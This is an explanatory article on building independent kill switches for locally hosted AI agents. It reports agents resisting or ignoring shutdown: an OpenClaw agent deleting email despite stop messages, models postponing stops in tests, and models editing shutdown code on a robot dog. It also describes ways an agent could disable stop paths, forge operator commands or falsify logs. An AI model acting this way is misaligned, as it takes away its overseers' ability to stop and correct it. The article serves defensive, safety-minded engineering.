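# Out-of-band kill switches and hardware interrupts for locally hosted AI agents

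## What out-of-band shutdown is and when it is independent

Out-of-band shutdown means stopping a computer through separate hardware, a separate network or its power supply, so that the stop works whatever the computer's own software is doing. System administrators use such channels to recover machines that have frozen or crashed, often in places no technician can quickly reach. The same channels can also stop an AI agent, which is an AI model together with a program that lets the model run commands and use tools without a person approving each step. Unlike a frozen server, which only fails to respond to a shutdown command, an agent with enough control over its machine could block the command or restart itself afterwards. It could do either by accident, as a side effect of a routine repair.

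A locally hosted agent runs on a machine its user controls, such as a desktop computer, a workstation or a company server. One widely used example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to a user's files, command line, email and calendar. Unlike an ordinary chat system, OpenClaw runs for long periods, stores its sessions and acts on outside resources, according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars (a form of bookmark) by May 2026, five months after its first code appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

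### The layers of the machine

Such a machine has seven layers that matter for stopping it. At the top is the model, which takes in text and produces text. Below it, the agent program turns that text into actions. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) stresses that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and that no email is sent unless the program with access to the account carries out the request. The operating system starts and stops programs and controls what each can access. Firmware is the software in the machine's chips that starts the hardware before the operating system loads. The mainboard carries the processor and the circuits for reset and power. The power supply converts mains current into the low voltages those circuits need, and the wall socket feeds the power supply.

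The model can run on the same machine as the agent program or on a remote one. AMD and NVIDIA both publish guides to fully local setups. In AMD's, Lemonade Server runs the model and OpenClaw supplies the loop that turns the model's outputs into actions. Some users instead have the agent program send each request over the internet to a company that runs the model. Cutting the network connection stops a remote model's instructions from reaching the agent, but a fully local agent can keep running without a network.

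How far down the layers an agent can reach depends on the rights the operating system gives its processes (running programs). According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks permissions in full for ordinary processes but skips all permission checks for privileged processes, which run as root. Windows and macOS similarly distinguish ordinary from administrative rights.

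| Layer | What an ordinary process can change | What a process with root can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A local copy that its own account owns | Any local copy, but not a remote one |
| Agent program | The program's code, if the same account installed it | The program's code |
| Operating system | The settings of its own account | Everything, including what runs at startup and what a shutdown command does |
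| Firmware | Normally nothing | Often the firmware itself, through updates, unless the chip accepts only versions that the manufacturer has signed |
| Mainboard | Nothing | The state of circuits that accept software commands, but not the wiring |
| Power supply | Nothing | Whether the machine asks for power, but not whether mains current arrives |
| Wall socket | Nothing | Nothing, unless the outlet takes commands over a network |

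*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* points out that agents of the OpenClaw type can already extend themselves by installing third-party add-ons or modifying their own code, so any stop function in that code is within the agent's reach from the start. At the mainboard and the levels below it, an agent can use only the commands that the circuits accept.

### In-band and out-of-band stops

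A stop is in-band if it needs the host's own software or ordinary network to work. The host is the computer that runs the agent program, including its operating system. In OpenClaw, for example, a user can abort the running task by sending "stop", "abort" or "halt" as a message on its own, according to its help pages.

A shutdown is out-of-band if it works through separate hardware, power or network, regardless of what the host's software does. Many servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the mainboard that can switch the server on and off. According to HPE's *Out-of-Band Management (OOBM)*, management interfaces of this type work independently of the operating system, even while the server is off, as long as it is plugged in. An operator can log in to the controller remotely and cut the server's power.

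Vendors and agencies use the term more loosely. Oracle's glossary entry *out-of-band (OOB) system management* applies it to any server management that still works when the network drivers or the server do not. Intel's *What Is Out-of-Band Management (OOBM)?* counts any channel apart from the corporate network. That includes purely software-based tools, which an unresponsive operating system or a cyberattack can take offline and which are in-band under the stricter definition. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) defines the term as an alternate path that isolates management traffic from operational traffic. It allows both kinds of traffic to share the same cables if the designer separates them logically, but calls physically separate equipment the most secure option and notes that it is expensive.

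"Kill switch" is an even looser term. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* uses it for management software outside the agent program that revokes the agent's keys and isolates it from other systems. According to the article, this separation prevents the agent from overriding the switch, but that holds only if the agent cannot reach the management software by some other route. If the software runs on the host, a process with root access can turn it off.

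### A test of independence

"Out-of-band" describes the route a stop takes, not whether the agent can interfere with it. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on "controls that the agent cannot alter, disable, or circumvent". An owner can apply this principle by asking four questions about every part of the stop path, which runs from the operator's decision to the halted machine and includes the button, wire, network, controller and switch.

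1. Can the agent alter it, for instance by editing a setting or replacing firmware beforehand?
2. Can the agent block it, so that the part stays intact but the signal never gets through?
3. Can the agent give it orders in the operator's name? A controller that asks only for a password obeys whoever supplies the password.
4. Can the agent undo its effect afterwards, for instance by having another computer switch the machine back on?

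A stop path depends on every one of its parts, so a "yes" for any part makes the whole path unreliable against that agent. A second path that shares no parts with the first can still work. The questions are about what an agent is able to do, so an owner can answer them without predicting its behavior. Experiments in which agents sabotaged stop requests are a reason to ask them.

The risk of someone giving orders in the operator's name is easy to overlook. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger took on the display name of an agent's owner and gave it orders. Without checking who was asking, the agent erased its own files, handed over administrative control and switched itself off. An agent could similarly pose as the operator to gain access to a power controller with a weak login.

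The test starts once the operator has decided to shut the agent down, so it doesn't cover how the operator reaches that decision. An agent with root can falsify the logs and status pages on its own host, so an operator who relies on them may never see a reason to shut the agent down. Perez notes more generally that an agentic system can corrupt the evidence for stopping it. Some of that evidence has to come from another device, such as a router that records traffic or a power meter.

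### Three cases of agent privilege

The answers depend on the agent's access, and three cases cover most situations. A *user-level agent* has the ordinary rights of one account on the host. A *root-level agent* has full administrative control of the host's operating system. A *credentialed agent* has root access and the operator's passwords, including those for management controllers, network equipment and switchable power outlets.

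Root gives an agent full control of the host, but the operator's passwords are a separate case because they open devices that root on the host cannot. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) formally defines an agent's privilege at each stage by two sets, the credentials within reach (*C*) and the actions it can execute (*A*), with weights α and β for their relative importance. Going from user rights to root mainly enlarges *A*, and only on one machine, whereas obtaining the operator's passwords enlarges *C*.

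In practice, the cases are not cleanly separated. By default, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the host without approval prompts. Its *Security trust model* describes the optional approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts where someone needs a strong boundary. It also advises treating anyone who can modify the configuration on the host as a trusted operator. An unconfined user-level agent can usually edit the configuration files, so under this rule it already counts as an operator of the agent program.

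An agent may also gain control of the stop path by stealing its password. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* places session tokens and the SSH keys used for remote logins among the secrets in the operating system layer. If the operator manages the power controls from the desktop the agent runs on and saves the password in a browser, even a user-level agent may be able to read it and operate the controls without gaining root. NSA describes a similar risk on company networks, where an intruder who compromises a login service shared by the management and ordinary networks can use it to cross from one to the other. The remedy in both settings is to keep the stop path's credentials off any machine or service the agent can reach.

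### A chat button and a power cord

A "stop" button in a chat window sends a signal over the ordinary network, through the host's operating system, to the agent program, which then ends the task. In OpenClaw, the signal goes to the Gateway, the central process that handles chat commands, according to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*. Conventional code ends the task, so the button works whatever the model outputs. But a user-level agent that can modify its own program can alter that code, close the connection to block the signal, or resume the task later. The button fails the test in all three cases of privilege. It is still the right first thing to try with an agent that is merely mistaken, because it is quick and leaves files and logs in order.

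Pulling the plug of a desktop computer gives the opposite result. Software on the host cannot alter the cord, control it with a password, stop someone from pulling it, or restore the current afterwards. This holds even for an agent with credentials, as long as the cord is the machine's only source of power. But a laptop has a battery, and a server may have two power supplies or a backup unit. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after their grid connection failed. Pulling the plug also requires someone in the room, and an agent that can send messages could ask a colleague to plug the machine back in.

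### Stopping a process, a machine or an activity

Even a perfect answer to the four questions covers only what the switch stops. Stopping a process ends one program, but the host stays on and another program may restart the process. For this reason, the first step in OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, written for owners who suspect an intrusion, is to quit the desktop application if it supervises the Gateway, and otherwise to terminate the Gateway process.

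Stopping a machine ends every process on it at once, so the operator doesn't need to know which ones belong to the agent. Stopping an activity means ending the agent's work everywhere, which may take more than one switch. After the stop, the OpenClaw procedure restricts network access, limits who can message the agent and replaces passwords and keys. Perez lists the limits of a halt at a single site. The program can start again on another server. If only the model stops, tool calls already issued still go through. A power cut halts the local machine but may corrupt the logs an investigator needs, and no halt at any site recalls a sent message or reverses a payment. Stopping one machine also leaves any copies on other machines untouched.

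### Levels of intervention

Policymakers have mostly focused on large providers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), for example, proposes chip kill-switches and limits on the links between chips, applied at data centres. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a broader view. It defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes believed to contribute to an ongoing harmful event, and groups switches by level of intervention, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has one or more owners, the parties with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Owners can act narrowly or broadly at each level. At the network level, they can block a single address or sever connections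 among many; at the infrastructure level, they can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

In Perez's account of a typical deployment, the model belongs to one firm, the agent program to another, and the electricity to a utility or data centre, so a full stop takes coordination. When the model also runs locally, one person usually controls everything from the model to the wall socket and can stop the agent without asking anyone's permission. But if that person is asleep or away, there is no model provider who can cut the agent off.

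Feldgoise and colleagues suggest questions to answer before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. For a single desktop, most of the answers are short. Verification still takes some care, because a computer can keep running after its screen goes dark.

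## What happens when the stop request goes through the agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to take no action until she approved. The agent began deleting email in bulk. Willison (2026) reposted Yue's account and a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running deletion commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she ended the deletions by killing the processes there.

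The deletions began because the agent had lost its instruction to wait for approval. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows that limit, the agent program replaces older material with a summary, a step known as compaction. Yue had tried the same request on a small test inbox without trouble, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she called this a "rookie mistake".

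Yue's stop messages failed for a reason other than compaction. OpenClaw already had a built-in stop command, as readers told Yue afterwards, but it required a message such as a plain "stop", so the program probably treated Yue's messages as ordinary conversation and passed them to the model. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger the command (OpenClaw, 2026). All three of Yue's messages now work, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. By default, a message that matches no stop phrase still goes to the model as guidance for the task under way, though users can choose a setting in which any new message aborts the run. To end a background process, the user has to ask the agent to kill it.

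### Asking the model and stopping the program

A stop that ordinary code carries out is much more reliable than one the model has to act on, though both are in-band. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured the difference. Agents had to run a routine health check on a server, and a halt order arrived after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 trials. They never mentioned the order when it came in command output, and when it came as a message in the conversation, they always acknowledged it, but only after finishing the remaining commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the order came in command output.

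Munirathinam then added a few lines of code around the agent's action loop to end it as soon as a halt order appeared. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, as expected from its design. When stopping was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials on the same task. Such code is a sensible addition to any agent program, but Munirathinam notes that it does not stop an agent running outside the loop.

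### Compliance in newer models

Most of those models are now old. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones by cutting off recordings of agents at work, adding a stop request and letting the model reply. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature. A separate program checks the signature, a code that only the holder of the operator's secret key can produce. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

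The recordings came from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which contains bug fixes in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, which contains command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with coding agents. Using 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six wordings of the request, ten points of interruption and seven models gave 63,000 tests. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

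Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. It is an open-weight model that can run on a good workstation, so a locally hosted agent might use a model like it. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at about 0.3% or below in all three settings. These figures exclude empty or garbled replies, which Biyani and colleagues count separately. On Terminal-Bench, such replies made up 6.0% of the total, and only 90.3% of replies were a clear stop.

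Most non-compliant replies on the two benchmarks simply contained the next command for the task, so an operator who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed them. When the models gave reasons, these included the unfinished task and doubts about who had sent the request. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that ended with an order to terminate as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Some replies look confused. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat cases with a usable label, the model agreed to stop but then chose the command for postponing.

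The researchers blocked every command the models proposed, so the tests measured only the models' replies, not whether a running process ended. They also did not test whether an agent would try to prevent the stop request from being sent. Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models, acting as judges, easily recognised the benchmark versions as tests but found the SWE-chat versions about as test-like as transcripts of real use.

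### Forged stop requests

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without signatures, so that the stop request arrived as plain text from an unidentified sender. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance rose to 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi and 23.0% for Fable 5. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, because these runs count a reply with no clear decision as non-compliance. The share of clear stops, which this scoring doesn't affect, still fell for six of the seven models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped more often without signatures.

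In another experiment, the researchers hid a stop order in material the agent read while working, such as a data file or code. The right response was to carry on, since anyone might have written the file. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases.

| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Non-compliance, signed request | Clear stop, signed request | Clear stop, unsigned request | Stopped by an order hidden in data |
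|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

Apart from DeepSeek, the three models that obeyed unsigned stop requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with a forged one. A model that sees only text has to infer who wrote it. If it tends to obey stop requests, any outsider who can get a sentence into its email or files can halt it, perhaps halfway through moving a database, but a model that tends to reject them will sometimes reject its own operator's. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes the same weakness in robots, which an attacker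 can paralyse without touching the hardware by exploiting the model's habit of following safety-related instructions.

A stop request sent through the agent therefore needs both authentication, meaning proof of who is giving the order, and a model that obeys. A signature supplies only the proof. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the checking program had confirmed that the request was genuine. An out-of-band stop also needs authentication, which a plug or a switch on the machine provides by requiring anyone who uses it to be in the room.

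### Resistance or ambiguous instructions

The best-known evidence that models may actively resist shutdown comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each new one with a command. Partway through, they saw a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering questions after that.

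Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the results changed with the wording of the instructions. With no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over literally everything else cut its rate to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing text in which a developer sets an agent's rules. The highest rate of interference they found despite an explicit instruction was 97%.

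Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* had already suggested in 2025 that ambiguous instructions were a simpler explanation for Palisade's first results. The researchers rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version. They counted the model as compliant only if its very next action was to request the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. It complied 7% of the time at first, and 84% once the user's message warned it to allow a shutdown. In many of the failures, the model tried to hand in or save its answers first. Compliance reached 100% when the instructions made clear that shutdown came before the maths and that the model should still make the request, and it stayed at 100% when the researchers told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. The same wording worked for o3 and o4-mini in 500 samples.

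These results weaken the case for a survival drive. A model that valued its own continuation should have reacted to the threat of being wiped, and none did. When the shutdown order came only after the maths was finished, all three models obeyed every time. The DeepMind researchers describe the danger as unintended harm caused by unclear instructions. They do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. A commenter on their post objected that the models still reasoned that a shutdown would interfere with the task and so should be avoided. This pattern worries safety researchers because it applies to almost any task. On this view, explicit instructions outweigh the reasoning for now but do not remove it.

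Palisade's evidence shows that some models will get around a shutdown to finish a trivial task, and that an ordinary instruction does not always prevent it. DeepMind's evidence shows that better instructions did prevent it for three models in this setting. It also shows that the experiment cannot establish a motive. Thorstad adds that most of the cases that remained after the instruction came from one of the thirteen models, and that nothing in the task was dangerous. For someone running an agent at home, the practical meaning of both sets of results is that the stop depended on how somebody had worded a prompt. A carefully worded prompt can also disappear during a long session, as Yue's instruction did.

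### A physical button connected to software

Palisade Research has also tested a stop that begins with hardware. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model had to patrol a room using a robot dog's camera and movement commands. Pressing a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" would switch the robot off at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code that handled it. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate in simulation, but not to zero.

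Ten physical trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The button's design is more informative than the rate. Pressing the button sent a signal to software that was supposed to shut the robot down. The model could edit that software, so the stop path failed the test of independence at that step, however solid the button was. An emergency stop on factory machinery avoids this problem by cutting power through its own wiring.

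### When the cause is unknown

When an agent keeps running after a stop request, the operator usually cannot tell why. The program may have failed to recognise the message, the model may have misread it, or the model may have prioritised its task over the request. Each fault needs a different repair, and finding the right one can take days. Cutting power to the machine stops the agent in all three cases, so the argument for an independent stop does not depend on settling the dispute between Palisade and DeepMind, or on agents becoming more hostile than they are today.

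Even the low failure rates of the newer models add up. If the average rate on SWE-chat held in live use, someone who told an agent to stop once every working day would see it fail to comply three or four times a year. Yue spent three minutes sending messages before she went to the machine. An owner can decide in advance to send one request, wait a few seconds, and then use a switch that the agent's software cannot affect.

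## Interrupts, reset lines and the power button

A short press of the power button on a computer's case signals the operating system to shut down or go to sleep, but the operating system can ignore the signal. The short press has the same weakness as the red button on Palisade's robot dog, because it relies on software that the agent may be able to change. Holding the button for about four seconds usually avoids this weakness, because a circuit on the mainboard switches the machine off whatever the operating system is doing.

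A short press of the power button reaches the operating system as a hardware interrupt. An interrupt makes the processor run different software for a while, but does not halt the machine.

### How an interrupt works

Devices send interrupts all the time, for example when someone presses a key or a network packet arrives. In the programming manual for its processors, Intel (2023) describes these steps:

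1. A device sends a signal, and the processor receives a number from 0 to 255 that identifies the interrupt.
2. The processor finishes its current instruction and saves its place, including the address of the next instruction.
3. It uses the number to find an entry in a table in memory. The entry holds the address of a handler, a routine written for that interrupt.
4. It runs the handler.
5. The handler's last instruction restores what the processor saved, and the original program continues where it left off.

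A program normally resumes after an interrupt. A handler can shut the machine down, but only if someone wrote it to do so. The operating system sets up the table of interrupt handlers when it starts, and only code with kernel privileges can make the processor use a different table, so a user-level agent can't replace the handlers. A root-level agent usually can, by loading its own code into the kernel, unless the kernel accepts only signed code.

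Software sometimes has to finish a step without being interrupted, so processors let it mask, or delay, ordinary interrupts. On Intel processors, the kernel does this by clearing a single flag. Many devices also have their own enable bit, which controls whether they send interrupts.

The power button has an enable bit too, according to the UEFI Forum's *ACPI Hardware Specification*. ACPI is the standard operating systems use to control power on most PCs. A press always sets a bit in a status register, but it causes an interrupt only if the enable bit is on. On machines with a single button, a software setting then determines whether the press triggers sleep or shutdown. A root-level agent can therefore disable the short press in software, and might do so innocently, for instance to keep a long job from being cut off.

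### Interrupts that the operating system cannot mask

Some interrupts reach the processor when the kernel has masked the ordinary ones. They still run a handler, so how useful they are for stopping an agent depends on who wrote the handler and whether the agent can replace it.

A **non-maskable interrupt** (NMI) mostly reports memory errors and other serious hardware faults. Some servers also have an NMI button, which a technician can use to make a frozen operating system save diagnostic data. The handler's address is entry 2 in the same table as the other interrupt handlers' addresses, so the operating system supplies the code and root can replace it. When Linux receives an NMI whose cause it cannot identify, it normally logs a warning ("Dazed and confused, but trying to continue") and keeps running. An owner can configure Linux to halt instead, but root can change that setting back. OSDev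 Wiki's *Non Maskable Interrupt* also points out that if the signal passes through another controller on its way to the processor, software can mask it there.

A **system management interrupt** (SMI) is harder for an agent to interfere with. It exists on x86 processors, the Intel and AMD type found in most PCs and servers, and takes precedence over an NMI. The processor saves its state, switches to a separate operating mode and runs a firmware handler. The operating system is suspended while the handler runs and normally cannot detect the interruption. According to *x86 System Management Mode*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, the handler has more privilege than the kernel and sits in memory that the kernel cannot access. Microsoft considers it more privileged than even the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

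The mainboard's manufacturer normally supplies the SMI handler. Firmware copies it into memory at startup and then sets a lock so that root cannot replace the code while the machine is running. This protection depends on the firmware setting several locks correctly. The checklist in OpenSecurityTraining's *SMM Conclusion* includes the memory lock, a second lock that prevents an attacker from suppressing SMIs, and a rule that only the SMI handler may write to the firmware chip. The second lock matters because the hardware sends SMIs only while a global enable bit is on, according to Intel's (2026) datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors. Owners can check most of these locks with free tools such as CHIPSEC, and a firmware update may fix a missing one.

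Even a well-protected handler may leave the machine running. According to OSDev Wiki's *System Management Mode*, the firmware's handler switches the machine off immediately when the power button is pressed, but only until an operating system takes over power management. After that, the handler just records the press and leaves the decision to the operating system. Someone who builds their own firmware could write a handler that always cuts the power. Intel lists general-purpose input pins and the switch that detects an opened case among the possible triggers. But writing such a handler takes specialist skill, and a mistake could leave the machine unable to start.

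Most Arm processors in computers and phones have **secure-world interrupts**. Arm's TrustZone divides the software on these processors into a normal world, which contains the operating system and its programs, and a secure world, which contains a small amount of trusted firmware. The firmware can route an interrupt to the secure world, so that when it arrives, the processor leaves the operating system and runs a handler in the secure world. With this routing, nothing in the normal world can mask the interrupt, and root cannot alter the secure world's memory.

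Root may still be able to change the copy of that firmware on disk or on a memory card. On a board that doesn't check signatures at startup, the altered version would run at the next boot. Secure boot prevents this by rejecting firmware without the manufacturer's signature, but it also prevents most owners from adding their own handler. A manufacturer could fairly easily offer a stop button that works this way, because operating systems on Arm usually switch the machine off by calling the same firmware.

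### Reset and power-good signals

When a signal arrives on the reset line, the processor stops what it is doing without running a handler or saving its place. It then returns to its starting state and runs the firmware from the beginning. If several events are waiting at once, Intel's processors put a reset in the highest priority class, above SMIs, NMIs and ordinary interrupts.

The reset button on a PC's case is wired to the chipset, the circuitry that links the processor to the rest of the mainboard, rather than straight to the processor. Intel's *Event Input Signals and Their Usage* explains that the chipset then attempts a "graceful" reset by first going through a set sequence of steps. It keeps the machine in reset for only 5 to 6 milliseconds, even if the button stays down, and cannot reset it again until someone releases the button. Jamming the button in therefore lets the machine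 start up again and blocks the next reset.

The power-good signal can hold a machine in reset for longer. The mainboard keeps the processor in reset until the power supply's voltages are stable and within limits, at which point the supply turns this signal on. *Power Management Interface Signals*, from the documentation of an Intel chipset, requires the main voltages to have been valid for 99 milliseconds before the chipset's power-good input becomes active. If the signal drops while the machine is running, the mainboard treats it as a power failure and resets. This line is a poor choice for a kill switch because most mainboards have no convenient connector for it. Intel also advises against using the chipset's power-good pin for a reset button, because it triggers a power cycle of the whole platform.

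### Holding the power button

Holding the power button for more than four seconds creates a hardware event that puts the machine into "soft off", the same state as after a normal shutdown. The processor and memory lose power, but a small standby supply stays on so that the machine can start again. The UEFI Forum calls this long press a power button override and describes it as a fail-safe for a system that has hung.

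On Intel machines, the chipset times the power button press and carries out the shutdown. Intel describes the shutdown as unconditional, requiring no response from the processor or any other part of the system, but says only that the chipset "attempts" a reset. In some newer designs, this circuitry is in the same package as the processor but still works separately from the part that runs programs. For the Core Series 3, Intel states that the shutdown needs no clock except the one that keeps the time of day.

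Intel's chipsets use a similar shutdown when the processor overheats. A normal shutdown involves a series of exchanges between components, and Intel reasons that an overheated component might not complete its part. The chipset therefore signals for the power to go off within a microsecond, without waiting for other components to respond. The same reasoning applies to a host that an agent controls, because it might not complete a normal shutdown either.

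The override has some limits that an owner should know about:

- ACPI recommends the override but does not require it. The standard also has a reduced-hardware mode without the usual power button circuit, and Linux on Arm uses that mode, according to *ACPI on Arm systems*. Such machines often have a separate power chip that handles the long press. Apple's Arm-based Macs don't use ACPI, but holding the button forces them off as well.
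- Four seconds is only the default. Intel's chipsets let the firmware choose a time between 4 and 14 seconds, and Intel's table for the NUC 12, a small desktop computer, gives more than six.
- Software may be able to affect the override on some boards. Paprocki (2008), in *ACPI "Soft-off" power button only rebooting system, not powering off*, described an AMD-based PC that a long press switched off under Windows XP but not once Linux had started, even after Linux had halted.

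Paprocki's is a single report about an old machine, and the cause may have been a fault in that board's firmware. Still, it shows that an owner can't rely on the standard alone to guarantee that the override works. An owner can test it in a minute by starting the operating system the agent will use, saving any open work, holding the button, and timing how long the fans take to stop. The test is worth repeating after a firmware update.

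On a board that passes this test, the override does well on the four questions about independence. A user-level agent cannot affect it. A root-level agent might if the firmware left the relevant settings unlocked, which is one reason to also keep a way to cut the mains power. Passwords make no difference because the button doesn't require one.

### Operating the buttons from a distance

The button works only for someone standing next to the machine, but an owner can add a remote control for it. On a desktop PC, cables connect the case's buttons to a block of pins on the mainboard called the front-panel header. Each button has two pins, one held at a low voltage by a resistor and the other at zero volts. Pressing the button connects them, and the chipset registers the voltage drop as a press. Intel (2026) specifies that the Core Series 3 ignores presses shorter than 16 milliseconds and always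 detects those of 18 milliseconds or more.

A microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, can imitate the press by connecting the same two pins. It should do this through a relay, in which current through a coil pulls a separate metal contact closed, or an optocoupler, in which a small light shines on a light-sensitive switch inside a sealed package. Both keep the microcontroller electrically separate from the mainboard, so a wiring fault on one side is unlikely to damage the other. Relay contacts work either way round, but a typical optocoupler conducts in only one direction, so a builder who uses an optocoupler has to find out which pin is at zero volts. The original button can stay connected.

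How long the contact stays closed determines what happens. On a PC that behaves as Intel describes, the results are as follows:

| Pins and duration | If the machine is running | If it is in soft off |
|---|---|---|
| Power, half a second | Asks the operating system to shut down or sleep | Switches the machine on |
| Power, 15 seconds | Forces it off | Switches it on, then forces it off |
| Reset, half a second | Restarts it | Does nothing |

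A 15-second press is a sensible stop command because it exceeds the longest hold time that Intel's firmware setting allows and leaves the machine off whether it was on or off before. A short press is risky as a remote command because it would switch on a machine that the operator wrongly believed was running.

The microcontroller also has to be out of the agent's reach. Plugging it into one of the host's USB ports is convenient but lets the host influence its power supply, and many microcontrollers accept new programs over the same cable. It should have its own power adapter and no data connection to the host. Its commands should come from a separate switch or from a network the host cannot reach, and the operator should keep its password off the host. An agent that has the password could still log in, so it helps to leave out any command that switches the machine on. An intruder could then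 use the device to shut the machine down but not to turn it back on.

Like the plain button, this circuit needs a working contact to stop the machine, so a broken wire or a dead microcontroller leaves the machine running and gives no warning. Factory safety equipment usually works the other way round, and the machine runs only while a signal is present. Regular tests are the simplest remedy.

### What a reset leaves undone

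A reset ends every program on the machine, including the agent, but leaves the disk unchanged. Within about a minute, the operating system is running again and starts whatever the owner or a root-level agent has set to start automatically. OpenClaw, for example, may be able to resume its earlier task from its stored sessions. Any changes the agent made to startup files or firmware also remain. The same is true when a watchdog timer triggers the reset or an operator sends it through a server's management controller.

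For this reason, a reset is a good remedy for a frozen computer but a poor way to stop an agent. A long press is better because the machine stays off until something switches it on again. Neither gives programs time to finish saving data, so an owner who has a choice should try an ordinary shutdown first. Before restarting, the owner can unplug the network cable and turn off any Wi-Fi. If the machine then starts from a clean USB drive instead of its own disk, it won't run the agent's files, and the owner can inspect them and remove the setting that starts the agent automatically before the agent runs again.

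## Watchdog timers and permissions that expire

A watchdog timer resets a machine when the machine's software stops sending the timer a regular signal. Engineers fit watchdogs to equipment that is hard to restart by hand, such as satellites and remote sensors, and many PCs and servers contain one too. A watchdog needs no operator, so it can act while an agent's owner is asleep or away. However, it reacts only when software freezes or fails, so it won't stop an agent that misbehaves while running smoothly.

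The watchdog circuit is a counter connected to a clock. When the watchdog starts, software loads a value into the counter, say 60 seconds' worth of ticks, and every tick lowers it by one. While the software is running normally, it regularly sends a heartbeat, a signal that returns the counter to its starting value. If the software freezes, the heartbeats stop, the counter reaches zero and the circuit activates the reset line, restarting the machine. According to Microcontroller Tips, a multistage watchdog can issue a series of fault alarms and restart the machine only if the error persists.

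### Windowed and question-and-answer watchdogs

Faulty software can keep sending heartbeats. Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part* gives the example of a processor stuck in a loop that sends them continuously, as fast as its clock runs. A basic watchdog accepts these signals and never resets the machine. A **windowed watchdog** also resets the machine when a heartbeat comes too early. If its window runs from 40 to 60 seconds after the last heartbeat, a heartbeat after one second causes a reset, and so does silence past 60 seconds.

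A **question-and-answer watchdog** requires the processor to compute a reply. Texas Instruments (2024) describes one in a chip for car electronics. The processor reads a question from the chip and writes back a four-byte answer calculated from it. The bytes must arrive in the right order, each at the right time. This catches a processor that still sends well-timed signals but no longer calculates correctly. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) presents the basic, windowed and question-and-answer types as stages in an evolution, and shows how several watchdogs can work together in one design.

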